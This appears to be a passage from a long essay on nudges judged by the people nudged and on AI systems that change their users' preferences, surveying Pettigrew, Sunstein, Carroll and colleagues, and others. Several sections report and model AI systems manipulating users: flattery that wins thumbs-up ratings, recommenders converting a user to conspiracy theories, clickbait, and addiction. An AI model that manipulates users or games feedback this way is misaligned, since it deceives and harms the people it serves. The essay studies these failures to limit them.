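Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge passes this test if the people it influenced judge afterwards that it made them better off. Those judgments may not be good enough, because people can be hasty or badly informed. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's standard for bad decisions, which are those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

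In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) counts a nudge as legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need, and no bias distorting their thinking. He adds that they must be glad of the nudge and not only of the choice, since someone who wants to make their own mistakes may be pleased to have eaten the salad but still resent the menu that nudged them towards it.

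Many nudges are easy to justify because people want the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and keeps forgetting his medicine, so his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Ted has been trying to quit smoking and finally succeeds when the government puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. The economist Robert Sugden suspected that few people would admit to a self-control problem like Ted's. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70% admitted to one, although he first told them that many people believe they have such a problem.

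In Pettigrew's pension example, you pay £140 a month into your pension, and the government nudges you to pay £200. The extra £60 would bring you more happiness in retirement than now, because you will be poorer then, but you care much less about your retired self than about your present self. Suppose the money is worth 6 units of happiness now and 10 later, and you count the later units at half. You would be giving up 6 to get 5, so you would object to the nudge however long you thought about it. But if the government regards such heavy discounting as a bias and considers an idealised version of you without it, that version would compare 10 with 6 and be grateful for the nudge.

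The planner must therefore decide which forms of discounting are rational before applying the test, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. Pettigrew rejects the simpler test of whether you will be glad once you retire, because it would permit nudging people into any sacrifice that benefits their later selves. He thinks the planner should nearly always use the person's own theory of rationality, unless the person holds it only because somebody misinformed them. So if you know the arguments and still think heavy discounting is reasonable, the government should not nudge you to save your £140.

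Infante and colleagues doubt that removing errors always leaves a preference behind. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a gap is hard to justify, but that doesn't tell us whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. Infante and colleagues argue that nudge theorists imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, without explaining that agent's psychology.

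### Happy Parent

In a manuscript that Pettigrew discusses, Paul and Sunstein raised another objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed about what is rational. A nudge can lead to a transformative experience, and the experience can give the person values that lead them to approve of the nudge.

Pettigrew's Happy Parent example is much like Paul's case of the contentedly childless person. A man prefers life without children but knows that he would probably come to prefer parenthood if he adopted a child. The government nudges him to adopt, he does, and his preferences change as expected. He is now sincerely glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test.

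Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong verdict. The government has steered the man towards something he did not want, knowing that he would come to want it. The idealising conditions do not change the verdict, because love for a child is not a bias or a gap in his information, and more time to reflect would only make the new parent surer.

A case adapted from Elizabeth Harman shows more clearly why later gladness can be a poor reason for a choice. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived after she recovers would face no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and will not wish she had had a different one. She can therefore truthfully say today that she would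 be glad she had not waited, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

Harman contrasts Deborah's case with that of someone who leaves a warm sofa on a winter night to go running because she will be glad she did. The runner's reasoning seems fine, since she presumably already cares about her health and her gladness would confirm that the run served it. Deborah's gladness would come from an attachment that the decision itself created, so it would not be evidence that she had chosen well.

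### Asking before as well as after

An obvious repair is a two-sided test, under which a nudge is legitimate only if the person would approve of it both before and after being nudged. The nudges in Happy Parent and Deborah's case fail this test. Because the approval is hypothetical, the planner need not warn people about a nudge that works only when they don't notice it.

Nudges that people oppose at first can still pass the repaired test. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who enjoys talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings make him stop. He is glad he stopped and can't imagine why anyone would talk on the phone while driving. If Jonathan had not known how dangerous it was, the warnings would pass, because he would have approved of them in advance had he been fully informed. They would fail the test if he had known the risk and thought the calls were worth it, because then he would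 not have approved.

Pettigrew objects to the two-sided test with a second adoption case, Unhappy Parent. The numbers represent how much the person values each life. Someone who doesn't adopt keeps their original values in both adoption cases.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
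| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge to adopt passes the test. But the nudge leads to a life they will value at only 12. If they had stayed childless, they would have continued to value their life at 120, with slight regret about not having adopted. Pettigrew thinks it would be better to leave them childless.

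The two-sided test misses this because it uses only the person's ranking of the options at each time, and adopting lowers the value of both options without changing their order. But the loss shows up only if we compare the parent's 12 with the childless person's 120, which requires a common scale for the two sets of values. Anyone who doubts that such a scale exists can keep the two-sided test, because for them Unhappy Parent is not a clear counterexample.

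### Pettigrew's replacement

Pettigrew also has the person judge the nudge both before and after it, but by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves (global utilities) instead of their values at the time (local utilities). A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it on both occasions.

Suppose that before the decision, the present self has three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter. In Unhappy Parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining childless, so the nudge fails. In Happy Parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for remaining childless. If the parent reverses the weights after adopting, adopting scores 98 and remaining childless still scores 12, so the nudge passes both before and after the adoption.

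Pettigrew therefore permits the nudge that made the original test look wrong, because the man's own averages favour adoption even though his present values do not. But the result depends heavily on how enthusiastic the man becomes about parenthood. If he would rate it at 128, adoption wins whenever his future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight, so he could block the nudge only by almost ignoring the values he would have as a parent. If he would rate it at 20, adoption would score 11 and the nudge would not be permitted.

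The weights cause more practical trouble. People rarely say how much their future selves should count, so a planner would have to infer it from their past choices and from remarks such as "I don't recognise myself in the person I'd become". Pettigrew thinks this is difficult but possible. But a government usually sets one default or designs one leaflet for everyone, and the same nudge may be legitimate for some citizens but not others.

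Many people have never set any weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that they would set weights that favour it, both before and after the nudge. Otherwise, the government would be choosing their ends for them. He concludes that this would be an abuse of power, like putting party propaganda in schools. He doesn't base the objection on autonomy, because the happy parent would pass the usual test of reflective endorsement. He suggests that the objection about power may also apply to any other actor with great power over a person's life.

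Pettigrew develops a test that he thinks some life-changing nudges could pass, but he admits that the knowledge it requires is "hard to come by".

### When people would be content either way

In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein conclude that the original test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whatever they chose. In Happy Parent, a nudge to adopt would pass, and so would a nudge to remain childless, since the man would keep his present values and be glad of them. A government that wanted more adoptions and one that wanted fewer could both cite his approval.

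Sunstein had already found the same pattern in smaller decisions. In his example, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. The test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike, but it can't show which of the two plans is better.

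One of the two ways Sunstein suggests for choosing a nudge is to see what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. An employer could require some new staff to pick an insurance plan with no default, then make the more popular one the default for everyone else. This makes sense for insurance but much less for parenthood, where other people's choices are a doubtful guide.

The other is to investigate directly which option makes people's lives go better. Paul and Sunstein also think that welfare may settle the life-changing cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives can be compared. An economist could assess Mary's case by comparing the premiums with the medical bills, but assessing a parent's would require an account of what a good life is. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) criticizes all the main accounts. He argues that measures of pleasure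 leave out things people reasonably care about, accounts based on preferences neglect people's biases, and lists of objective goods underrate how much people differ. He recommends deferring to people's choices when they are informed and unbiased, unless those choices clearly damage their lives. That is a reasonable working rule for a regulator, but it doesn't settle the parent's case, because a parent's choices depend on which life they have already led.

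Sugden thinks nudges in such cases are plainly paternalistic. Sunstein agrees, and says he and Thaler meant the test to limit what paternalists may do, not to show that such nudges aren't paternalistic. He also admits to some discomfort about planners who succeed by altering preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

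In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges* gives the price as €2 in each direction at peak times and less at other times, with a maximum of €6 a day. The charge is one of the few policies for which researchers measured approval before, during and after, although it is not a nudge, since it makes one option more expensive.

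Stockholm's mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls, but the small Green party then demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) analysed six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table leaves out respondents who did not know how they would vote.

| Survey | Stage | In favour |
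|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

Opponents had called for a referendum, confident that they would win. The politicians held it in September 2006, after the trial, and 53% voted to keep the charge. If they had held it a year earlier, voters would probably have rejected the charge.

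Learning how well the charge worked doesn't explain why support for it rose, although most commentators thought it did. Traffic across the line had fallen by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, but people's beliefs about the effect on congestion improved only slightly in 2006. By 2010 those beliefs were back at roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge did nothing, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, since support among drivers who often paid rose from 15% to 53%. Some drivers may have learned that their lives went on much as before, but people without cars changed their minds too.

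Eliasson's preferred explanation is that few people have a settled opinion about road pricing, so they base one on their views about a more familiar issue. During the fight over the trial, the charge came to stand for high taxes and hostility to drivers. After the referendum, politicians agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass, and the charge became a dull technical matter. On this account, people's deeper values stayed the same and only their idea of what the charge stood for changed. He acknowledges that parts of this explanation are speculative.

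Later research points more towards habit. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced a charge in 2013. It attributes most of the rise in support to status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever arrangement is in place, and none to larger benefits than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and also concluded that people had mainly come to accept the existing situation, while their underlying attitudes had changed little.

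Many people in Stockholm did not notice that their views had changed. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more favourable that year, but when a 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so. If people forget that they ever opposed a policy, their approval can't come from comparing how they feel now with how they felt then.

The idealising conditions are supposed to remove status quo bias, so 68% support does not show that the charge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. But the same bias probably inflated the opposition in 2005, when free roads were the status quo. As with the mugs, we know that at least one of the answers is distorted, but we cannot learn the undistorted answer by correcting for the distortion. Eliasson also reports that people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, felt much as people in Stockholm had before the trial. People in all three cities had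 similar views about the environment and traffic. So people seem to have been content with whichever system they had, as Mary was with her health plan.

There is still a good case for the charge, because it reduces congestion and emissions that affect other people. But Eliasson is troubled by the idea of advising politicians to override voters on the grounds that the voters will be pleased later. Von Weizsäcker's preference entrepreneurs also bet that people will later approve, but they risk their own money, and customers can refuse to buy. Stockholm's drivers had to accept the trial, though they could at least vote on it afterwards.

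### Ratings at the end of a conversation

AI developers often ask users to rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, and these ratings help train the next model. The developer is in effect applying the "as judged by themselves" test, because users judge the reply after it has had a chance to influence them. But none of the idealising conditions holds. A user may rate advice within seconds, before finding out whether it was any good, and perhaps while enjoying the flattery that came with it.

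In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the AI assistant Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, but among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where there was evidence that users had already acted on distorted judgements or in ways that were not true to their values. Some users who had sent personal messages written by the assistant later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

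A developer could get closer to the real test by asking users again a month later, once they know how the advice turned out. That would identify the messages they regret, but not the assistant that soothed Alice, who is still satisfied. The developer could also tell her what the assistant did and ask whether she is glad of the influence as well as the result, as Pettigrew recommends. She might object to the influence even now. If she doesn't, the developer would have to know what she would have said before the soothing began, which can't be learned from ratings collected afterwards.

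## Eight objectives for an AI that changes its user's preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which is to judge a conversation by the preferences the user has at its end. They put all eight into one mathematical model and work out, for each, what a system that maximised it perfectly would do to its user.

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that never changes. The extended version has five parts:

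- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of outlooks the person can have. An outlook, θ, covers everything that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person with outlook θ would give to that step.

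Because T depends on the action, the system can change the person as well as the world. Each outlook has its own reward function, which we can also use to score moments when the person has a different outlook. For example, someone can be appalled today at the thought of being manipulated next year, even if they would be happy about it then.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the full version of Bob's example, showing him conspiracy theories makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

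| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| The believer's outlook | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this material and the believer always does, and each preference covers even the times when Bob would hold the other outlook. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions in every situation) is best according to every outlook the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous, so the developer has to decide which outlook to use to score each step.

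The real-time reward objective scores each step by the outlook Bob has at that step. The totals depend on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Conversion wins at any horizon longer than two steps.

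The final reward objective scores every step by the preferences Bob ends up with. It favors converting him even over a single step, because once converted, Bob would give the conversion 100, whereas an unconverted Bob would give inaction only 10.

The initial reward objective evaluates everything by Bob's initial reward function, so the assistant leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer learned that function, the same objective keeps him a believer. If he loses interest by chance, the assistant draws him back in against his wishes at the time. Retraining the assistant regularly may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

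A defender of real-time reward could say that if conversion were so bad, original Bob should have scored it lower than −100. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that both outlooks use the same scale, which is the problem Pettigrew's matching intervals were meant to solve.

Real-time reward can favor influencing someone even when all of their outlooks prefer inaction. In another constructed case, inaction scores 5 per step and influence 0 under the original outlook, while inaction scores 25 and influence 20 under the changed one. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth totals 185, because the changed person rates both options higher. Carroll and colleagues think that a system should respect what all of a person's outlooks agree on. Pettigrew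 drew the opposite conclusion from his example of an unhappy parent, whom he would leave childless even though they prefer parenthood both before and after adopting.

### Why the numbers cannot pick the judge

A developer could treat θ as part of the state, as the theory of rational addiction treats past smoking, but that would not settle which θ to use to evaluate each step. The user may start a step with one θ and end it with another, and the step may score differently under each.

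Carroll and colleagues also prove that we can turn any rule for scoring whole histories into an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function. We do this by including the entire history in the state and giving all the reward at the end. Since this works for every such rule, it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

Their example of Diana uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she assigns −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Exercise makes her energetic, and she then assigns 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the assistant to leave Bob alone, but no objective calculated only from the rewards and probabilities can treat the two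 cases differently.

One could object that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes them, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions. But they doubt that developers could ever discover and represent everything relevant to the situations a general assistant will face.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

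Three of the eight objectives depend on the inaction baseline, which is defined in the model in terms of probabilities. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability of any course their outlook could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

Under this definition, a system influences its users even if it changes them only as a side effect of pursuing something else. Earlier work on incentives usually left such side effects out. Welcome changes count too, so an assistant that helps a shy user enjoy company has influenced her.

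A news feed always has to show something, so its "inaction" must be defined. Carroll and colleagues define it as showing ordinary news, because a feed based on readers' votes would probably show that by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated clickbait as the default, a feed that switched to ordinary news would count as influencing its readers.

### The eight objectives side by side

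In the table, r_t(θ) is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the reward for step t under outlook θ. The initial outlook is θ₀ and the final one is θ_H. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

| Objective | Score | Closest precedent | Original Bob's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | A life's value as the sum of its moments | Converts him, if the horizon exceeds two steps |
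| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | The "as judged by themselves" test | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | The young nobleman's document | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · r_t(θ) | Von Weizsäcker's test for advertising | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that do not influence the person | A strict duty not to interfere | Does nothing |
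| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the current step only | Present bias with a β of 0 | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen outlook θ* | The long-run self, or a fully informed chooser | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: every outlook must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice, and the two-sided test | Does nothing |

Pettigrew's weighted average would also fit this notation, with a weight on each self's rewards, but it is not among the eight.

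The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems come close to this objective when engineers train them to maximise clicks over time, because people click according to their preferences at the time. Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement, but not if the system has shaped that judgement. Carroll and colleagues class the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback as final reward, since flattery, a confident tone or the omission of an awkward fact can raise a reply's score.

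Initial reward counts only a person's original preferences, so changing those preferences doesn't in itself raise the system's score. But the outcome that scores highest by the original preferences may still change the person, as it does for the reluctant poet. The objective can also stop people from improving. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It will go on encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

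Natural shifts reward avoids some of this lock-in by scoring the system at each time with the preferences the person would have had if it had done nothing. Charlie's chatbot would then adjust to the way he would have matured without it, but it would not help him mature faster. The objective also inherits any flaws in how people's preferences develop on their own. If a woman would have gone on accepting hunger, the assistant is scored by preferences that accept it. These preferences can still favour influencing the person. The poet's ambition would have lasted if his assistant had left him alone, so under this objective too, the assistant makes him a poet.

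The constrained version maximises real-time reward while forbidding any influence. It is safe in all the main examples, but in most of them it allows only inaction. Almost any useful conversation changes how a person's outlook develops, at least slightly, and the constraint as written rules out even small changes.

Privileged reward works well if someone picks the right outlook, θ*. Candidates include what a person would want "if [they] knew more, thought faster", as Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in 2004, and the judgement of an ideal observer who is all-knowing, impartial and calm. Nobody will ever be in such a state, so developers would have to guess the ratings that someone in it would give. Even a well-chosen θ* could lead the system to turn the actual person into someone quite different, if θ* favours actions that do so.

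### How far ahead the system looks

Myopic reward is meant to prevent manipulation by making the system ignore the future. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to give up reward now in order to have an easier user later. The theorem about people who can change only once supports the worry about systems that plan further. It also assumes that nothing happens by chance. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future, as scored in real time. If

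r̄ (attainable after the change) − r̄ (best attainable without it) > ε

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The cost of bringing about the change is finite, while the gain grows with every further step. For example, if changing a user costs 1,000 points once and then raises her average from 10 a day to 11, the change pays for itself in just under three years. It makes no difference to the theorem whether she has learned to love chamber music or lost interest in her friends.

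Short planning horizons have their own dangers, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site rates an ordinary story 5 and a sensational headline 8, but after falling for the headline rates the next story 1. A system that plans for one story picks the headline. A system that plans for two stories shows ordinary news first and the headline second, for a total of 13, because starting with the headline would total only 9. It still uses the headline because its plan ends before the reader's distrust can lower a rating.

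Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also warn that a system that can plan far enough ahead to stop serving clickbait may be able to plan far enough ahead to make people addicted. A longer horizon does not always increase the danger, however. In one of their constructed cases, influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps, becomes worthwhile for the system at six and stops being worthwhile at sixteen.

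A system with a one-step horizon may still act as if it plans further ahead. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The system picked only the next video, but its forecast depended on everything the user and the system would do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its forecasts are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like one that plans for the whole session. Real forecasts are imperfect and users' circumstances change, so nobody knows how closely actual recommenders approach this.

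Two objectives under which the system leaves Bob alone also fail in the clickbait example. Initial reward keeps using the trusting reader's reward of 8 after she has lost her trust, so the system serves her clickbait headlines indefinitely. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because she would have kept trusting the site if it had stuck to ordinary news.

### Better by every outlook

Carroll and colleagues designed the eighth objective, ParetoUD, to allow influence without deciding which kinds are legitimate. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if

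EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every outlook θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the total reward that outlook θ expects from the whole interaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one outlook without making it worse for another. Each outlook compares only its own scores, so no common scale is needed.

Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to do either or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up. But Taylor ranks staying undecided last now, and would still do so as a cook or a teacher, so under this objective the assistant may encourage either career.

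Such agreement is rare. Original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory the assistant might show him, so the assistant must do nothing. For the same reason, Diana's trainer has to leave her on the sofa. All the other objectives can produce a policy that is worse than having no system by the standards of some outlook. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

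The test is even stricter than these examples suggest, because a single outlook can rule out an action even if the person will probably never have that outlook. Suppose a user wants to learn Italian and would be glad to have learned it. If her assistant could also persuade her to despise foreign languages, that outlook is reachable and counts against the lessons. The test therefore permits a system to do less when it has more ways of changing people. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same weakness.

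### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has complete information about which outlooks a person could reach and how each action would affect that person. In practice, developers would have to learn this from other users and assume that people with the same outlook change in the same way. Paul doubted that average parents were a good guide to how parenthood would affect any one person. But the objectives fail even with complete information, so better data would not fix them.

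The examples are small and their rewards are stipulated, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The meaning of "do nothing" is another weak point. The model also can't directly represent higher-order preferences, because R_θ scores an action and what happens in the world, but not a change in the person's outlook. A user who wishes she enjoyed opera, or who objects to being changed without her knowledge, can express this only through scores for particular actions.

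Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard of optimal behaviour exists when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### Limits on influence instead of a single judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they try to limit it. In their model, preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's identity and their values. The model separates beliefs from preferences, and the system's actions from the design of its interface, which people control. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints.

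| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ · (conflict between layers at t) ≤ a set tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by the final outlook ≤ a set tolerance |
| Bounded influence | d_t ≤ δ at every step, and Σ d_t ≤ B |
| Accurate beliefs | Expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t, for every belief that shapes preferences |
| Open options | When unsure what the person wants, preserve their ability to shape their own future (no formula) |

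Here γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight, and d_t is the distance at time t between the person's average outlook with the system and their average outlook under a baseline. The baseline can be something other than inaction, so for a teaching program it might be how a student would develop with a human tutor.

The constraint on beliefs would probably protect Bob, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate. This improves on the eight objectives, which can't distinguish his numbers from Diana's. Reflective endorsement helps less because, like final reward, it evaluates the change by the person's final preferences.

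Pursuing inner coherence may harm the person. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support their family but whose job is undermining family life, and they suggest revising the goal of earning more. But their formula measures only how much the layers conflict, so the system would score just as well by teaching this person to care less about the family.

Kanwal and Tran present δ, their limit on influence, as a cap on the speed of change, but the formula caps how far the person may be from the baseline at any time. It therefore allows a sudden change of up to δ but forbids any larger change, however gradual. Because the formula compares average outlooks, it would also register no influence from an assistant equally likely to push someone left or right by the same amount. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares the full range of probabilities and would detect this influence.

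On this approach, good change is limited and well informed, and the person endorses it at the end. Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their five constraints are uniquely correct. They concede that a baseline without intervention suits cases of manipulation but not addiction or discrimination, where leaving preferences on their present course would preserve the harm. Someone still has to decide which changes are improvements and set B, δ and the tolerances accordingly.

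### Holding people to their past

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied lock-in by asking what happens to people whose assistants keep pulling them back towards what they used to value. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and so are the values that would best suit their social surroundings. People learn from their surroundings and their neighbours, while each assistant keeps a running record of its user's values and draws the user towards that record.

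For one person whose surroundings change at a steady speed v, the calculation is short. Let w be how fast the person learns from the surroundings, λ how fast the assistant updates its record, and α how strongly it pulls. The person then trails behind the surroundings by

(α + λ) · v / (λ · w)

With the study's default values for the other settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag is 0.04 if the assistant exerts no pull. It rises to 0.08 at the default pull of 0.1 and to 0.2 at a pull of 0.4. Utility falls as the lag grows, so a stronger pull always makes people worse off in this model.

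Users can't easily notice this, because the gap between their values and the assistant's record settles at v/λ, which is 0.02 however strong the pull is. People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep relying on it as they and the assistant both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

People with strongly anchoring assistants also recovered more slowly from sudden changes in their surroundings. After one extreme shock, those with a pull of 0.1 soon adapted, while those with a pull of 0.5 were still far from recovered about 120 steps later, when the simulation ended. The model's equations imply slow adaptation rather than permanent lock-in, because a person without neighbours eventually catches up if the surroundings stop changing.

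Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values no longer suit their surroundings, the assistant should steer the user less strongly toward its record of those values and update the record faster. If it only steers less strongly, it will later draw the user back toward the outdated values. Both changes require the assistant to know which values suit the user's surroundings, which a real assistant would have to infer from indirect signs.

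They call α "alignment strength", although it measures how far the assistant draws people towards their past rather than how well it carries out their requests. They compare such an assistant to someone who ignores Pettigrew's advice and gives all the weight to past selves.

The result depends heavily on how the model defines utility, which is highest when a person's values match what their surroundings reward. A person who adapts faster therefore has higher utility by definition. Elster's fox would score well for giving up on the grapes, and so would Jayamma for accepting lower pay than the men at the brick kiln. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might help them, but the model would show only a loss of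 utility.

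## Measured AI influence and the standards developers and lawmakers apply

In the formal models, the amount an assistant changes its user is an assumption chosen to suit the example. Measuring how much real systems change people requires experiments, and there are few. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, write that the drift of people's preferences during long relationships with AI has had "surprisingly little empirical attention". Much of what researchers know about how people respond to computers comes from single sessions.

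### How much answers change without any AI

To detect such drift, one first needs to know how much people's answers vary anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked laypeople to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, how much they drank and how many violent crimes they had committed. The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks.

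Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new random layout so that people would not recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated how often a person gave their most common answer. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times would score 0.8. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the features conflicted, and people who considered many features or took longer to answer were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. The link between inconsistency and difficulty is weak evidence for this,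 because random noise is also most likely to change close decisions.

They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether the models from two sessions predicted the same choices. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. These participants may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which kind occurred.

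This instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained AI models on each person's answers and tested them on held-back answers. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Random variation in people's answers could produce such a gap even if the models had not gone out of date. If someone departs from their usual answer at random a fifth of the time, even a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong 20% of the time. But when the researchers trained a model on a single session, its errors for the unstable group also tended to increase as more time passed. This happened for three of the four training sessions, and constant noise would not explain it.

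Suppose a company questions its users before and after a week with its assistant and finds that 15% of their answers have changed. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed 6% to 20% of their answers with no assistant involved. Averaging over many users would mostly cancel out random changes, but not a shift in a common direction, such as when people simplify a task as it becomes familiar. To attribute the shift to the assistant, the company needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without using it. The 6% to 20% range is specific to unfamiliar, hypothetical choices. Transplant doctors might change fewer answers, and anyone might change more over a year than over two weeks.

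### Enjoying a companion less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial that followed what people wanted over four weeks. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% finished the trial. They used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B and adjusted its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity at a chosen strength. The model's behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had experiences of its own.

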